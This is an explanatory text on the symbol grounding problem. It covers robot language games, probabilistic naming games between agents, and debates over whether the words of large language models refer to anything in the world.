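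Rosenstein and Cohen's robot does better on this point. If its readings match the start of the wall prototype but the bump sensor does not trigger, its prediction was false, and the robot has the data to detect the error.

Müller goes further and argues that nothing could meet the condition. An agent without goals isn't trying to do anything, so none of its uses of a symbol can count as more successful than another. It is like a sunflower turning towards the light, and we have no reason to say that its symbols mean anything. If an agent does have goals, they must be either built in or supplied from outside, and Taddeo and Floridi reject other people's systems on exactly those grounds. Müller points out that even the evolution of meaning over many generations would fail to meet the condition, since what a species passes on is innate.

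Müller's argument works against the Z condition as Taddeo and Floridi apply it, but it is less clear that it works against their wording, which bans only *semantic* resources. Müller thinks that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no meanings. If so, a designer could give a robot the goal of keeping its battery charged without giving it any meanings. Taddeo and Floridi similarly remark that goal-directed behaviour may evolve from chemical mechanisms that need no semantic resources. On this reading, an agent with goals could meet the Z condition, but Taddeo and Floridi would have to reconsider some of their earlier verdicts. For example, they criticised Kismet partly for having built-in drives.

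### Infants and a weaker condition

As Taddeo and Floridi apply the Z condition to robots, it forbids built-in biases and teachers, but human infants have both. According to research that Cohen and Beal cite, infants are born with a limited ability to recognise the same object in different light, at different distances and from different angles. They can also recognise by sight something they have explored only with their mouths. Later, adults teach them words, which can change their categories. In an experiment described earlier, ten-month-olds merged two groups of animals after hearing one name for both. If built-in biases and teachers were enough to make meaning borrowed, children's words would have no meaning of their own.

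Taddeo and Floridi accept that people have an innate readiness for language, a language ready to learn and a community that speaks it, but they say we cannot assume any of this for a robot. This restriction is reasonable if we want to explain how meaning first arose in a world without any. It is not a good test of whether a particular system's symbols have meaning now, because a child's word "green" has meaning even though the child had all this help and learned the word from a parent.

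An engineer's involvement seems to matter only if it affects what the robot can do, unless meaning also depends on history. Those who attribute the robot's meanings to its designers could say that a child's biases come from natural selection, which has no meanings to pass on, while a robot's come from an engineer, who has many. But if evolution somehow produced a robot identical to one from a laboratory, the two would sort the same objects, make the same mistakes and learn from them in the same way. Some theories that tie meaning to function would still treat them differently because of their histories.

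A weaker condition could allow built-in biases, goals and teachers, and ask three things of the system instead:

- Its symbols stay linked to things when nobody interprets them.
- It applies them correctly to new cases, beyond those that someone has labelled for it.
- It can find out from its own dealings with the world that it has applied a symbol wrongly, and change its categories as a result.

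A child who calls a cow "horse" meets this condition if she can later correct herself, even if her parents taught her both words. The vending machine fails because it never changes how it sorts coins, no matter how many it gets wrong. FOTOC fails because it cannot be wrong. Kismet also fails if Taddeo and Floridi are right that it learns "green" as the name of a single object rather than a colour.

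Araki's robot meets the first two requirements reasonably well, since it could describe objects it had not learned. It falls short on the third because its program chose among clusterings by how well they predicted people's words. It would help to make a fairly small change so that the program holds back some of the robot's touch readings and keeps the clusterings that best predict them. The robot might then group yarn with soft toys and be right by its own standard, but it would have more trouble talking to people who distinguish the two.

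## Can a group of robots create shared symbols?

Groups of robots that started without any vocabulary have created shared words for colours, positions and household objects. They play *language games*, in which one robot names something, another responds, and both adjust their words and categories. Each robot still has to form its categories from its own sensor data, and designers supply the rules of the game.

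### Steels's claim

In 2008, Steels declared that researchers had solved the symbol grounding problem. He meant that they now understood enough to build groups of agents that organise their own grounded symbols.

Steels thought that, in one sense, robots had used grounded symbols since the early 1970s. The robot Shakey could follow a command to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid. But Shakey's programmers had worked out what counted as "big" and as a "pyramid", so the meanings came from them. Steels considered this the justified part of Searle's criticism. To answer it, robots would have to establish the links between words, categories and things themselves.

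His solution requires robots to have bodies and a task that makes some distinctions matter. They also need ways to form categories, invent words, and align both with those of other robots.

### One round of the colour game

Steels's main example is a guessing game about colours. The players are humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall, which walk up to a table with coloured samples on it. One round goes as follows:

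1. **Perception.** Both robots look at the samples, say a red, a green and a blue one. One robot, picked at random, is the speaker, and it chooses a sample to talk about, say the red one.
2. **Categorisation.** The speaker looks for a category that includes the red sample and excludes the other two. Each category is a region around a typical colour, called a prototype. If no category works, the speaker adds a new prototype.
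3. **Naming.** The speaker says its word for that category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. **Pointing.** The hearer looks up its own category for "wabado", checks which sample fits, and points to it.
5. **Adjustment.** If the hearer points to the red sample, both robots strengthen the link they used between word and category, and weaken competing links. If it points to another sample, they weaken the link they used. A hearer that doesn't know the word guesses its meaning from the feedback after the failed game.

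The robots also keep scores for their categories, so a category that helps in the game becomes stronger. Words that succeed get used more often, which gives them more chances to succeed. After a while the whole group settles on the same words, without any robot needing an overview of the group.

Steels reports almost total success in an experiment with 20 agents. He also had agents practise telling the samples apart without exchanging words. They learned to do this too, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another. Naming therefore helped to align the categories, though they never became identical.

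The samples on the table affect the robots' categories as much as the rules do. If the researchers put out only shades of blue, the robots develop fine distinctions among blues. The researchers can therefore influence the categories without specifying any of them.

### The Talking Heads

Steels's *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015) describes a much larger trial from the summer of 1999. Cameras in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris faced whiteboards showing coloured geometric shapes. The agents were programs that travelled between the cities over the internet and took control of a camera to play. Members of the public could create agents, send them to a site, and teach them words.

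The population grew to just under 2,000 agents, which played 400,000 games. Over the first 200,000 games, their success rate was generally between 70 and 80 per cent. The agents accumulated 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but eight words made up about 80 per cent of use. Four of these words were for positions, including "wogglesplat" for left and "sesubipu" for right, and the other four were for colours or lightness.

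People also contributed to the agents' vocabulary. Three of the eight most common words were "down", "empty" and "rouge". Early on, the agents in Paris came to use "green" for red things, and Steels started teaching his own agents "rouge" instead. "Rouge" later became the usual word for red, though his lessons may not have been the reason.

The experiment also went badly in its first days, when the agents' success dropped and their vocabulary collapsed. Steels and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan then discovered that the part of the program that gave agents feedback did not work at all. After they repaired it, the agents quickly built up a successful vocabulary. This suggests that feedback is essential, but other changes may also have helped. The team fixed other bugs, improved the lighting, and simplified scenes that Steels thought even people would have found too confusing.

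### Two LEGO robots and four lights

Paul Vogt was the first to have mobile robots play Steels's games. *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary* (Vogt, 2015), a thesis he defended in 2000, describes two small LEGO robots, each with four light sensors, that played guessing games about four lights.

Vogt calculated that the robots would succeed in about 29 per cent of games by chance. They could not do much better than 80 per cent, because in about a fifth of cases the hearer had not detected the light that the speaker was naming. In the basic version, they averaged 35 per cent over 5,000 games. After Vogt improved the robots' gearing and changed several settings, success rose to about 75 per cent by the end of 10,000 games. One change let a hearer learn the intended meaning of a word it had misunderstood.

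To adjust their words, Vogt's robots used a rule that makes the competition between words easy to follow:

new score = η × old score + (1 − η) × X

η is a number between 0 and 1. After a successful game, X is 1 for the link the robot used and 0 for its competitors. If η is 0.9 and two competing links both have a score of 0.5, the link the robot used rises to 0.55 and the other falls to 0.45. After a misunderstanding, the robot multiplies the score of the link it used by η.

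A light looks different from every position, so the robots formed far more categories than there were lights. In one experiment, they formed more than 2,500 categories that could distinguish a light from its surroundings. About 500 of these were useful in successful games, and the robots covered them with 16 words, only six of which were common. The robots therefore grouped different views of the same light in large part through words. But Vogt had made this easier by scaling each robot's readings so that its strongest sensor always read 1. Which sensor was strongest depended on the light, so the correct grouping was already prominent in the data.

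A more serious criticism is that the program compared the two robots' internal descriptions to establish whether they meant the same light. Real robots, like people, would not have access to each other's internal descriptions. Vogt did this because having the robots physically point at lights had not worked well.

Vogt also tried a version in which the robots received no such help. The hearer counted a game as successful whenever it could find a meaning for the word that fitted the scene. By this measure, the robots succeeded in about 82 per cent of games, but they referred to the same light in less than 25 per cent, which is below chance. Vogt later got this kind of learning to work in simulations, but he concluded that robots need extra cues to learn a vocabulary as large as a person's.

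Vogt concluded, with qualifications, that his robots had solved the grounding problem. Following Peirce, he defined a symbol as something that already has a meaning, which left only the technical problem of building one. But we still need a reason to think that the robots' words are symbols by this definition. Vogt left open whether the words had meaning in the philosophical sense.

### From symbol grounding to symbol emergence

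Taniguchi, Nagai and their co-authors called Harnad's problem ill-posed because it starts with a designer's tokens. According to the 2018 survey by Taniguchi and colleagues, it also conflates the words we exchange with the tokens in our minds. A robot could use the word "cup" in conversation without having any single internal token for cups. The survey therefore replaces the grounding problem with the problem of *symbol emergence*, which is how a community comes to share symbols and how its members learn, use and change them.

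This approach relies on Peirce's account of symbols, which Steels also used. Peirce held that a symbol consists of a *sign*, an *object* and an *interpretant*, which is the sign's effect on someone who perceives it. The interpretant relates the sign to the object. For example, if a host in the north of England announces that "tea" is ready, one guest may expect a hot drink and another an evening meal, so the same sign leads them to different objects. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore treat a symbol as a process of interpretation that can change with the context and the community.

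In a *symbol emergence system*, people's categories affect which words a community adopts, and those words affect how each person categorises things. Nobody controls the result, but everyone has to adapt to it to communicate.

This describes the social side of language, which Harnad's eight conditions leave out, but it does not answer his question of whether a robot's word "cup" would still be connected to cups if no person interpreted it.

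### A naming game with probabilities

Hagiwara, Kobayashi and colleagues (2019) modelled this two-way influence mathematically in *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization*. They started from models like MLDA, in which one hidden category explains the data from several senses, and split such a model between two robots. A shared word takes the place of the hidden category, and the two robots take the place of the senses.

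Suppose robots A and B look at the same bottle from different angles. Each has put the bottle into a category of its own, and neither has access to the other's category. Each robot also has a table of how likely each of its categories is, given each word. A round then has four steps:

1. The speaker picks a word at random, favouring words that go well with its category for the bottle.
2. The listener compares this word with its own current word for the bottle, and either accepts the new word or keeps the old one.
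3. The listener updates its tables and categories.
4. The robots swap roles.

In the second step, the listener accepts the new word with probability

z = min(1, P(c | new word) / P(c | current word))

where c is the listener's category for the bottle. If the new word fits the category at least as well as the current word, the listener always accepts it. If the new word fits half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. The listener can calculate all of this from its own table.

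To see what the rule achieves, suppose there are only two words, "bolo" and "kiti", which are equally common overall:

| | bolo | kiti |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A's category, given the word | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of B's category, given the word | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The two multiplied together | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Share of the total | 64% | 36% |

The last row shows what a single robot would calculate if it had access to both categories. It would rate "bolo" slightly better than the other word. In the game, neither robot has all these numbers.

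When A is the speaker, it picks "bolo" with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, and "kiti" with probability 25 per cent. If B's current word is "kiti" and it hears "bolo", it accepts "bolo" with probability 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. If B's current word is "bolo" and it hears "kiti", it always accepts "kiti", because 0.5 / 0.3 is more than 1.

In 1,000 copies of this game, the shares in the table would give 643 with "bolo" as the current word and 357 with "kiti". In the next round, 25 per cent of the 643 switch to "kiti", which is about 161. "Bolo" is heard in 75 per cent of the 357 and accepted in 60 per cent of those, so about 161 switch back and the shares stay the same. If "kiti" were more common than this, more games would switch away from it than towards it until the balance returned. The shares also stay the same when B speaks, with about 134 games switching in each direction.

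This works because A's opinion counts only in how often A offers each word, and B's only in how often B accepts it. The joint model gives each word a weight of P(w) × P(c_A | w) × P(c_B | w), where P(w) is how common the word is. When A speaks, it already offers words in proportion to P(w) × P(c_A | w), so the ratio in the acceptance rule supplies only the remaining factor, P(c_B | w). Statisticians call this method the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*. If both robots accepted every word instead, "bolo" would be the current word 75 per cent of the time after A spoke but only 37.5 per cent after B spoke.

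The robots therefore reach the same conclusions, on average over many rounds, as one robot with both sets of sensors. But these conclusions follow from the model, which may still be wrong about the world. For example, if both cameras make a bottle look like a can, the robots can agree on the wrong word.

### What robots can learn from each other

In the 2019 experiment, two cameras photographed ten objects, such as a cup, a stapler and scissors, from different angles. The agents could use 15 words and exchanged them over 300 rounds. Hagiwara and colleagues used *kappa* to measure how well the agents' words matched, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 with the acceptance rule, 0.57 when the listener accepted every word, and 0.01 when it rejected every word.

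The naming game, however, had little effect on how well the two agents' categories agreed. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.89 when the agents rejected every word and 0.92 with the naming game, a difference that could have been chance. The agents had little left to learn from each other because they had similar views of the same objects and their visual features came from a network trained on labelled photographs.

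Hagiwara, Furukawa and colleagues (2021), in *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence*, gave the agents more to learn. They used recordings of 40 objects that a robot arm had looked at, shaken and gripped. When both agents had all three senses, kappa reached 0.98, but the naming game again did nothing for their categories. The researchers then left one agent with a single sense and paired it with an agent that had all three. These are the scores for the agent with one sense, where 1 would mean that it sorted the recordings perfectly by object:

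| Its only sense | Rejects every word | Naming game | Accepts every word | One model with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Sound | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Touch | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The naming game roughly doubled the scores for sight and touch, and in every row it did about as well as a single model with access to both agents' data. It barely lowered the scores of the partner with three senses. But when the agents accepted every word, even the partner's score collapsed, from 0.87 to 0.04 in the case of sight. A learner must be able to reject words that make no sense to it, at least until some agent has a reliable vocabulary.

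The agents could also use words to predict each other's sensations. One agent named an object, and the other used the name to predict what the object looked like, then picked the closest image. It picked the right object in five of the six examples that Hagiwara and colleagues show.

These results depend on generous conditions. The researchers set both the number of words and the number of categories to 40, the same as the number of objects. Both agents' data came from one robot, and their sounds were the same recordings with different random noise added. Each object counted as its own category, so the scores measure how well the agents recognised individual objects, not whether they found general categories such as "bottle".

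### Do people play this way?

*Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) tested the acceptance rule on pairs of people. The participants categorised objects independently and suggested names to each other, on the assumption that both were looking at the same object. The researchers then compared each decision to accept or reject a name with the rule's acceptance probability.

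The rate at which people accepted names varied with this probability, and the rule predicted their decisions better than four alternative models. This is good evidence that people take their own categories into account when someone suggests a name. It is weaker evidence for the exact ratio, since a rule can predict better than four alternatives and still be only roughly right. Okumura and colleagues conclude only that people followed the rule to some extent.

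### Collective predictive coding

Taniguchi has extended the idea from pairs of agents to whole societies. *Predictive coding* is the theory that an agent predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to improve its model of the world. According to the *collective predictive coding* hypothesis, a society does something similar when it develops a language. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of several people who see an apple from different positions but settle on the word "apple", which each can use to predict their own observations.

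*System 0/1/2/3* (2025) writes the hypothesis as a formula:

q(w, z₁, …, z_K | o₁, …, o_K) = q(w | z₁, …, z_K) × q(z₁ | o₁) × … × q(z_K | o_K)

Here o₁ is what the first person observes, z₁ is that person's internal representation of it, w is the shared language, and K is the number of people. Each q is a probability the system estimates. The formula splits the job into two parts: each person forms representations from their own observations alone, and the group then works out a language that fits all the representations. According to *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025), certain language games do the second part without anyone collecting the representations in one place.

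Researchers have since applied the idea to things less tangible than apples. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) proposes agents that regulate their own bodily states and use a naming game to share concepts of emotion. Emotion is an interesting case because nobody can point to another person's anger as they can to a bottle.

The hypothesis is still mostly a way of describing language, and there is limited evidence that language works this way. *Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025) calls the view of language as a collectively formed representation a "hypothetical idea". The mathematics proves that a certain game can combine what different agents know, but not that human conversation is such a game. People also use words to flatter, exclude and deceive, and a word that spreads for these reasons may not help anyone predict what they will observe.

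Even the mathematical result is narrower than the hypothesis. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) states it for two agents exchanging words while the evidence stays fixed. But the agents in the experiments also revise their categories as they exchange words, and a society has far more than two members.

### Does agreement show grounding?

Two programs without sensors could agree to call the twelfth entry in a database "wabado", but nothing would connect their shared word to the world. Critics can therefore object that a language game does not ground symbols, and that its players must already have grounded categories for an agreed word to refer to anything in the world.

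The experiments partly support this objection. In the 2019 naming game, the agents' categories matched almost as well without communication as with it. Apparent agreement can also be misleading. Vogt's robots counted 82 per cent of their games as successes, but they were usually referring to different lights.

However, Steels did not intend the game to replace sensory categories. His robots have cameras and form their own prototypes, and a game succeeds only if the hearer points to the right sample. Communication then changes which categories the robots keep. It made agents' colour categories more alike, grouped hundreds of views of a light under a few words, and helped an agent with only a camera to distinguish objects it had confused. In the last case, the agent's words depend partly on its partner's microphone and pressure sensors, but they are still linked to objects without a human interpreter.

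### Who supplies the game?

The designers of these experiments had the robots take turns, attend to the same thing, and change their scores after each game. They also chose the rule for accepting words and, in Hagiwara's experiments, the number of words. *From joint attention to shared symbols* acknowledges that its model leaves out word forms, syntax, and the origin of the exchange protocol.

Steels can reply that the rules of the game contain no words and no categories. The same rules produce different vocabularies when the samples on the table change, and nobody could work out "wogglesplat" or its meaning from the program. When another researcher asked what was innate in his agents, he named basic machinery, such as a memory that links items in both directions. Turn-taking and a scoring rule seem to be machinery of this kind. Even Taddeo and Floridi's Z condition would allow such machinery,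 since it bans only built-in or imported meanings.

Pointing is harder to defend in this way. A robot that treats an outstretched arm as picking out one sample on the table is already treating one thing as a sign of another. Its designers have given it this simple sign, and it uses the sign to learn all the others. Vogt's difficulties with pointing suggest that this is substantial help. Human infants may get some of the same help from evolution, so it does not prove that the robots' words lack meaning. But the colour game explains only how robots can get from pointing to words, not how they could acquire a first sign.

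Steels wrote that something is meaningful if it matters in some way, for example for survival or social relations. A forager's survival can depend on the colour of a mushroom, but the difference between red and blue matters to Steels's robots only because they score points in the game by naming it.

By Harnad's standard, the words in the colour game are not yet symbols, because the robots cannot combine them into statements. Steels and his colleagues have since worked on games that produce grammar, and on words for positions that depend on whose point of view the speaker takes. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Kaplan used dog-like robots to study a more basic step, how turn-taking could begin.

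## Are the words of language models grounded?

In a footnote to his 1990 paper, Harnad wrote that someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary would do no better if given the whole of Chinese literature. Training a language model comes close to that experiment. Language models learn from more text than anyone could read, and they can define the word "zebra", translate it and write a story about a zebra. Researchers disagree about what this means for Harnad's claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether such models understand what they read and write.

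A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "horse" is close to the one for "donkey" even if the training data contain no pictures of either.

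If the footnote was a prediction about performance, it was wrong. Language models easily answer the kind of question that programs of the 1980s got wrong, such as whether a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. But Harnad was asking about meaning, and his test also required a system to pick out the things its words stand for.

### Harnad on ChatGPT

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) set out his later view in a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4. He was surprised by how much the model could do, but still concluded that it understood nothing.

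As with the zebra, a description can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in the description. So grounding has to begin with the senses, which a model that has only text lacks. In Harnad's view, such a model therefore has neither direct grounding, through the senses, nor indirect grounding, through descriptions.

The model can still ground words for its users, who have the experience it lacks. In this way it is like a dictionary, whose words depend on the experience of the people who wrote it. Harnad mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Her other senses gave her enough categories to learn language, and she could then have learned the rest by chatting with GPT.

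The argument covers only words that refer to something. The word "if" does not, so a model can learn to use it entirely from text.

Harnad suggests that "benign biases" in language help models do so well without grounding. The sentence "the cat is on the mat" doesn't resemble what it describes, but across billions of sentences, what people say and don't say may form patterns that resemble the world, and only a system with that much text could detect them. He also wonders whether models benefit from something like categorical perception, an idea that fits Cacioli's results with numbers. Harnad calls these ideas hunches and does not test them.

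The first hunch matters most here. If text contains patterns that resemble the world, it gives a model more information than a dictionary's circular definitions do.

### The octopus and the shape of language

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the grounding problem with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself, although it has never encountered the things they write about, such as coconuts.

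Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore consider an octopus that the castaways never detect, and ask whether the word "coconut" in its messages means anything apart from the meaning the castaways read into it.

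Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, answer that the patterns in the messages sent over the cable have causes in the world. They borrow Anders Søgaard's example that people use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they come across mountains, trails and campsites together. Photographs contain traces of the same patterns, so a network trained only on text and one trained only on images may arrange their vectors in similar ways.

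If they do, it should be possible to match words with pictures without ever being told which belong together. Suppose one network gives similarities for three words and another gives similarities for three pictures:

| Words | Similarity | Pictures | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 1 and 2 | 0.7 |
| Dog and truck | 0.2 | 1 and 3 | 0.3 |
| Cat and truck | 0.1 | 2 and 3 | 0.1 |

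The best match assigns "dog" to picture 1, "cat" to picture 2 and "truck" to picture 3, because the pairs of words and the pairs of pictures then have the same order of similarity. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories this way with up to 100 per cent accuracy. A version of the method that can handle larger problems correctly classified 51.1 per cent of the images in a standard ten-category test, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In another study, a program matched two new words with two new images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time when it already had 21 matched concepts to compare them with, and about 90 per cent when it had 83.

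Ramidi and Scharp suggest that an octopus with a camera could use this method to work out what the castaways were talking about. This seems right, but without the camera, the arrangement of the octopus's words doesn't determine what they refer to. Three towns at suitable distances from one another would fit "cat", "dog" and "truck" as well as the three pictures do. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that a matching structure is not enough for reference, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of things.

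Ramidi and Scharp rely on causal history as well as structure. On their account, "dog" refers to dogs rather than towns because people's experience of dogs, not of towns, helped cause the patterns in how they use the word. But then the causal history determines the referent, and the matching structure is only evidence that this history left a trace.

The evidence also has limits, some of which Ramidi and Scharp discuss. Part of the similarity between networks may come from the methods that produce the vectors. Shared structure also doesn't always come from real things. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Ramidi and Scharp use this example against Huh and colleagues' *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks are converging on a model of reality itself. They think the networks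 instead reflect the world as people experience it.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the problem of how a model's vectors could be about anything in the world the *vector grounding problem*. They think people talk past one another about it because "grounding" has at least five meanings:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it is about.
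- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- **Relational grounding** connects a word to other words.
- **Communicative grounding** is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects a word to stored facts, as in a database.

They think only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four connect representations to more representations or depend on representations that already have meaning. They raise the same objection to Harnad's own solution, since connecting "horse" to a stored image of a horse doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. Harnad could reply that his system also has to sort real horses correctly, which connects it to more than its own images.

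Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. The model's internal states must be causally connected to things in a way that carries information about them, and learning or selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it does not have that function, so it cannot misrepresent a fire.

They argue that a text-only model can meet the first condition through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can talk about it because we learned the word from people who are connected to it. A language model is connected to uranium in the same way, but through one more link.

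The comparison shows that a particular word can refer to something without direct contact, but it is less clear that every word could. Someone who learns about uranium from a book already has experience of metal, weight and danger, whereas a text-only model has no experience of anything. Harnad objected that not every word can get its meaning from descriptions in other words, and the uranium example doesn't answer this. If reference depends on a word's history rather than on what its user can recognise, the example does support the view that a model's words refer to things.

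The second condition is harder to meet because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several of a model's answers to the same question, often partly by how truthful they are. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and the model is then trained to produce answers that this program scores highly. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, so a model trained this way fails at part of its task when it gives a false answer.

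But the rankers can reward only what they *believe* to be true. If they all think bulls hate the colour red, a model that agrees with them will score well. We could describe the model's job as being truthful, in which case the feedback was faulty, or as pleasing the people who rank it, and the training fits both descriptions. Harnad's mushroom forager doesn't have this difficulty, because it learns from getting sick.

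Other critics would reject the approach even if the feedback were perfect. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that most expressions have several possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions can settle which is correct, and that language models have no such intentions. This objection concerns what a model means by a sentence, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be *about* things. They leave open whether it understands language or performs speech acts.

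Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, regards grounding as something living things achieve by encountering a world that matters to them. On this view, theories like Coelho Mollo and Millière's only add more descriptions, and a description of grounding is not grounding. That is true, but a description can still correctly identify which things have grounding. The more serious part of Cojocariu's view is the claim that only living things with concerns can have it.

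### Borrowed or inherited?

Luciano Floridi, who helped to formulate the Z condition, thinks that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the human route, a person consults reliable content and interprets it. On the other, a person types a prompt, a model produces tokens and the person interprets those. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is *sound* if

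P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims the user draws from the model's output. The formula requires every claim in P_AI(h) to be in P_human(h) too. A claim that is only in P_AI(h) counts as a *hallucination*.

Suppose two people ask a language model "What is the capital of Georgia?" One is going to the Caucasus and the other to the southern United States. "Tbilisi" is a sound answer for the first traveller but not for the second. To give an answer that is sound for both, the model has to make only claims that are right in both situations, such as that Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the state.

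By this definition, a model that repeats a mistake found throughout the reliable content is not hallucinating. A person could discover the mistake by going to look. Floridi and colleagues' diagram shows this as an arrow from people to the world, which they call experience, and it has no such arrow for the model. The model produces sensible answers because people have already grounded the text it learned from.

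This describes the difference between people and text-only models precisely, but it doesn't show that an indirect connection to the world doesn't count as a connection. The diagram starts with no arrow from the model to the world. It would also need redrawing for a model that receives camera images.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts much the same facts but reaches a more favourable conclusion. Rhee objects to treating reference as a hook between one word and one thing. "Paris" can bring to mind a capital, a museum, a terrorist attack or a childhood trip. People with different associations can still talk about the same city, because they can answer questions about it, accept corrections and tell it apart from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised pattern of uses a *referential profile*.

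We can't see inside each other's heads, so we judge whether people are referring to Paris by how they use the word. Their uses leave traces in text, which training turns into numbers. A model that continues "The Louvre is in" correctly, and doesn't place the Louvre in Texas, shows something like part of the pattern of use we look for in people. Rhee compares the model to a book, whose words also come from human practice. Unlike a book, a model produces new sentences to suit the context. Rhee concludes that models may have derivative reference, inherited from people, without human understanding.

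Rhee's account explains well why a model's words are not empty marks. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model refers to Paris or only predicts what people would write about Paris, since both would produce the same profile. The practical difference is in what the model can do outside the conversation. If everyone who could read disappeared, a text-only model could still print "coconut", but it could not use the word to find one. By that standard, the model still depends on its readers to connect the word to coconuts.

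### A controlled test

Harnad originally proposed a mechanism that links names to sensory input. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for such a mechanism inside small networks they trained from scratch.

The network learned from transcripts of adults talking with young children, which included notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". Each word got two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the network, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were initially as different as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn any connection between them.

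The researchers then tested 100 common nouns. In one example, the note says that a child asked for a new *book*, and the child says "I love this". The network has to predict the next spoken word. In the control condition, the note mentions a toy instead. The researchers measured the network's *surprisal* at the spoken word "book", which is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave it. The gain from the matching note is

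gain = surprisal with the wrong note − surprisal with the matching note

averaged over ten contexts for each word and the 99 other nouns. If the network gives "book" a probability of 2 per cent after the matching note and 0.1 per cent after a wrong one, the surprisals are 3.9 and 6.9 in natural logarithms, so the gain is 3.

The gain grew steadily during training in *transformers*, the design behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. At first, it was larger for words whose two tokens often occurred near each other in the training data. Later, this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing, which suggests that the networks had learned more than how often tokens occur together.

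An older design, the *LSTM*, failed the test. It processes a text in order and compresses it into a running summary. It learned which tokens occurred together, but the matching note hardly helped it predict the spoken word. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's inability to look up an earlier item by its content.

Transformers do this with *attention heads*, small parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that mainly carried information from the noun in the note to the position just before the predicted word. They called these *aggregate heads* and found them mostly in the middle layers. They then switched off the aggregate heads and, as a control, the same number of other heads chosen at random.

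They repeated the experiment with photographs in place of notes. In the control condition, an image-editing program painted over the object in question. The image features came from DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without any text. These are the average surprisals at the end of training:

| | Written notes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 4.77 | 7.69 |
| Random heads off | 4.76 | 8.11 |
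| Aggregate heads off | 5.62 | 8.96 |

If these are natural logarithms, the right word was typically less than half as probable with the aggregate heads switched off as with random heads switched off. This is good evidence that the networks use the aggregate heads to get from a scene to a word.

How much the experiments by Wu and colleagues show about grounding depends on what serves as the environment. In the first experiment, the "environment" consists of notes that people wrote in words, so the network connects one set of symbols to another. Harnad agreed with Christiansen and Chater that networks of this kind do not ground symbols, and Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can also be seen as a study of how symbols bind to one another. The experiment with photographs is closer to what Harnad had in mind, though the gain there was smaller. But people took the photographs and wrote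 the conversations about them, and the network could not pick anything up to check whether its word was right.

### One child's camera

A child also learns from sights and speech that occur together, but gets far less data than a language model. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake tested how much a network could learn from part of what one child saw and heard. The child had occasionally worn a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life, with transcripts of what people said to the child.

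Their network used contrastive learning to match each utterance with frames from the same moment. Nobody labelled the objects for training. The utterances often did not describe the frames, since people talk about things that are out of view. In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and chose among four pictures from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time over 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It could also recognise some objects in pictures unlike the recordings, with a plain white background, but much less reliably.

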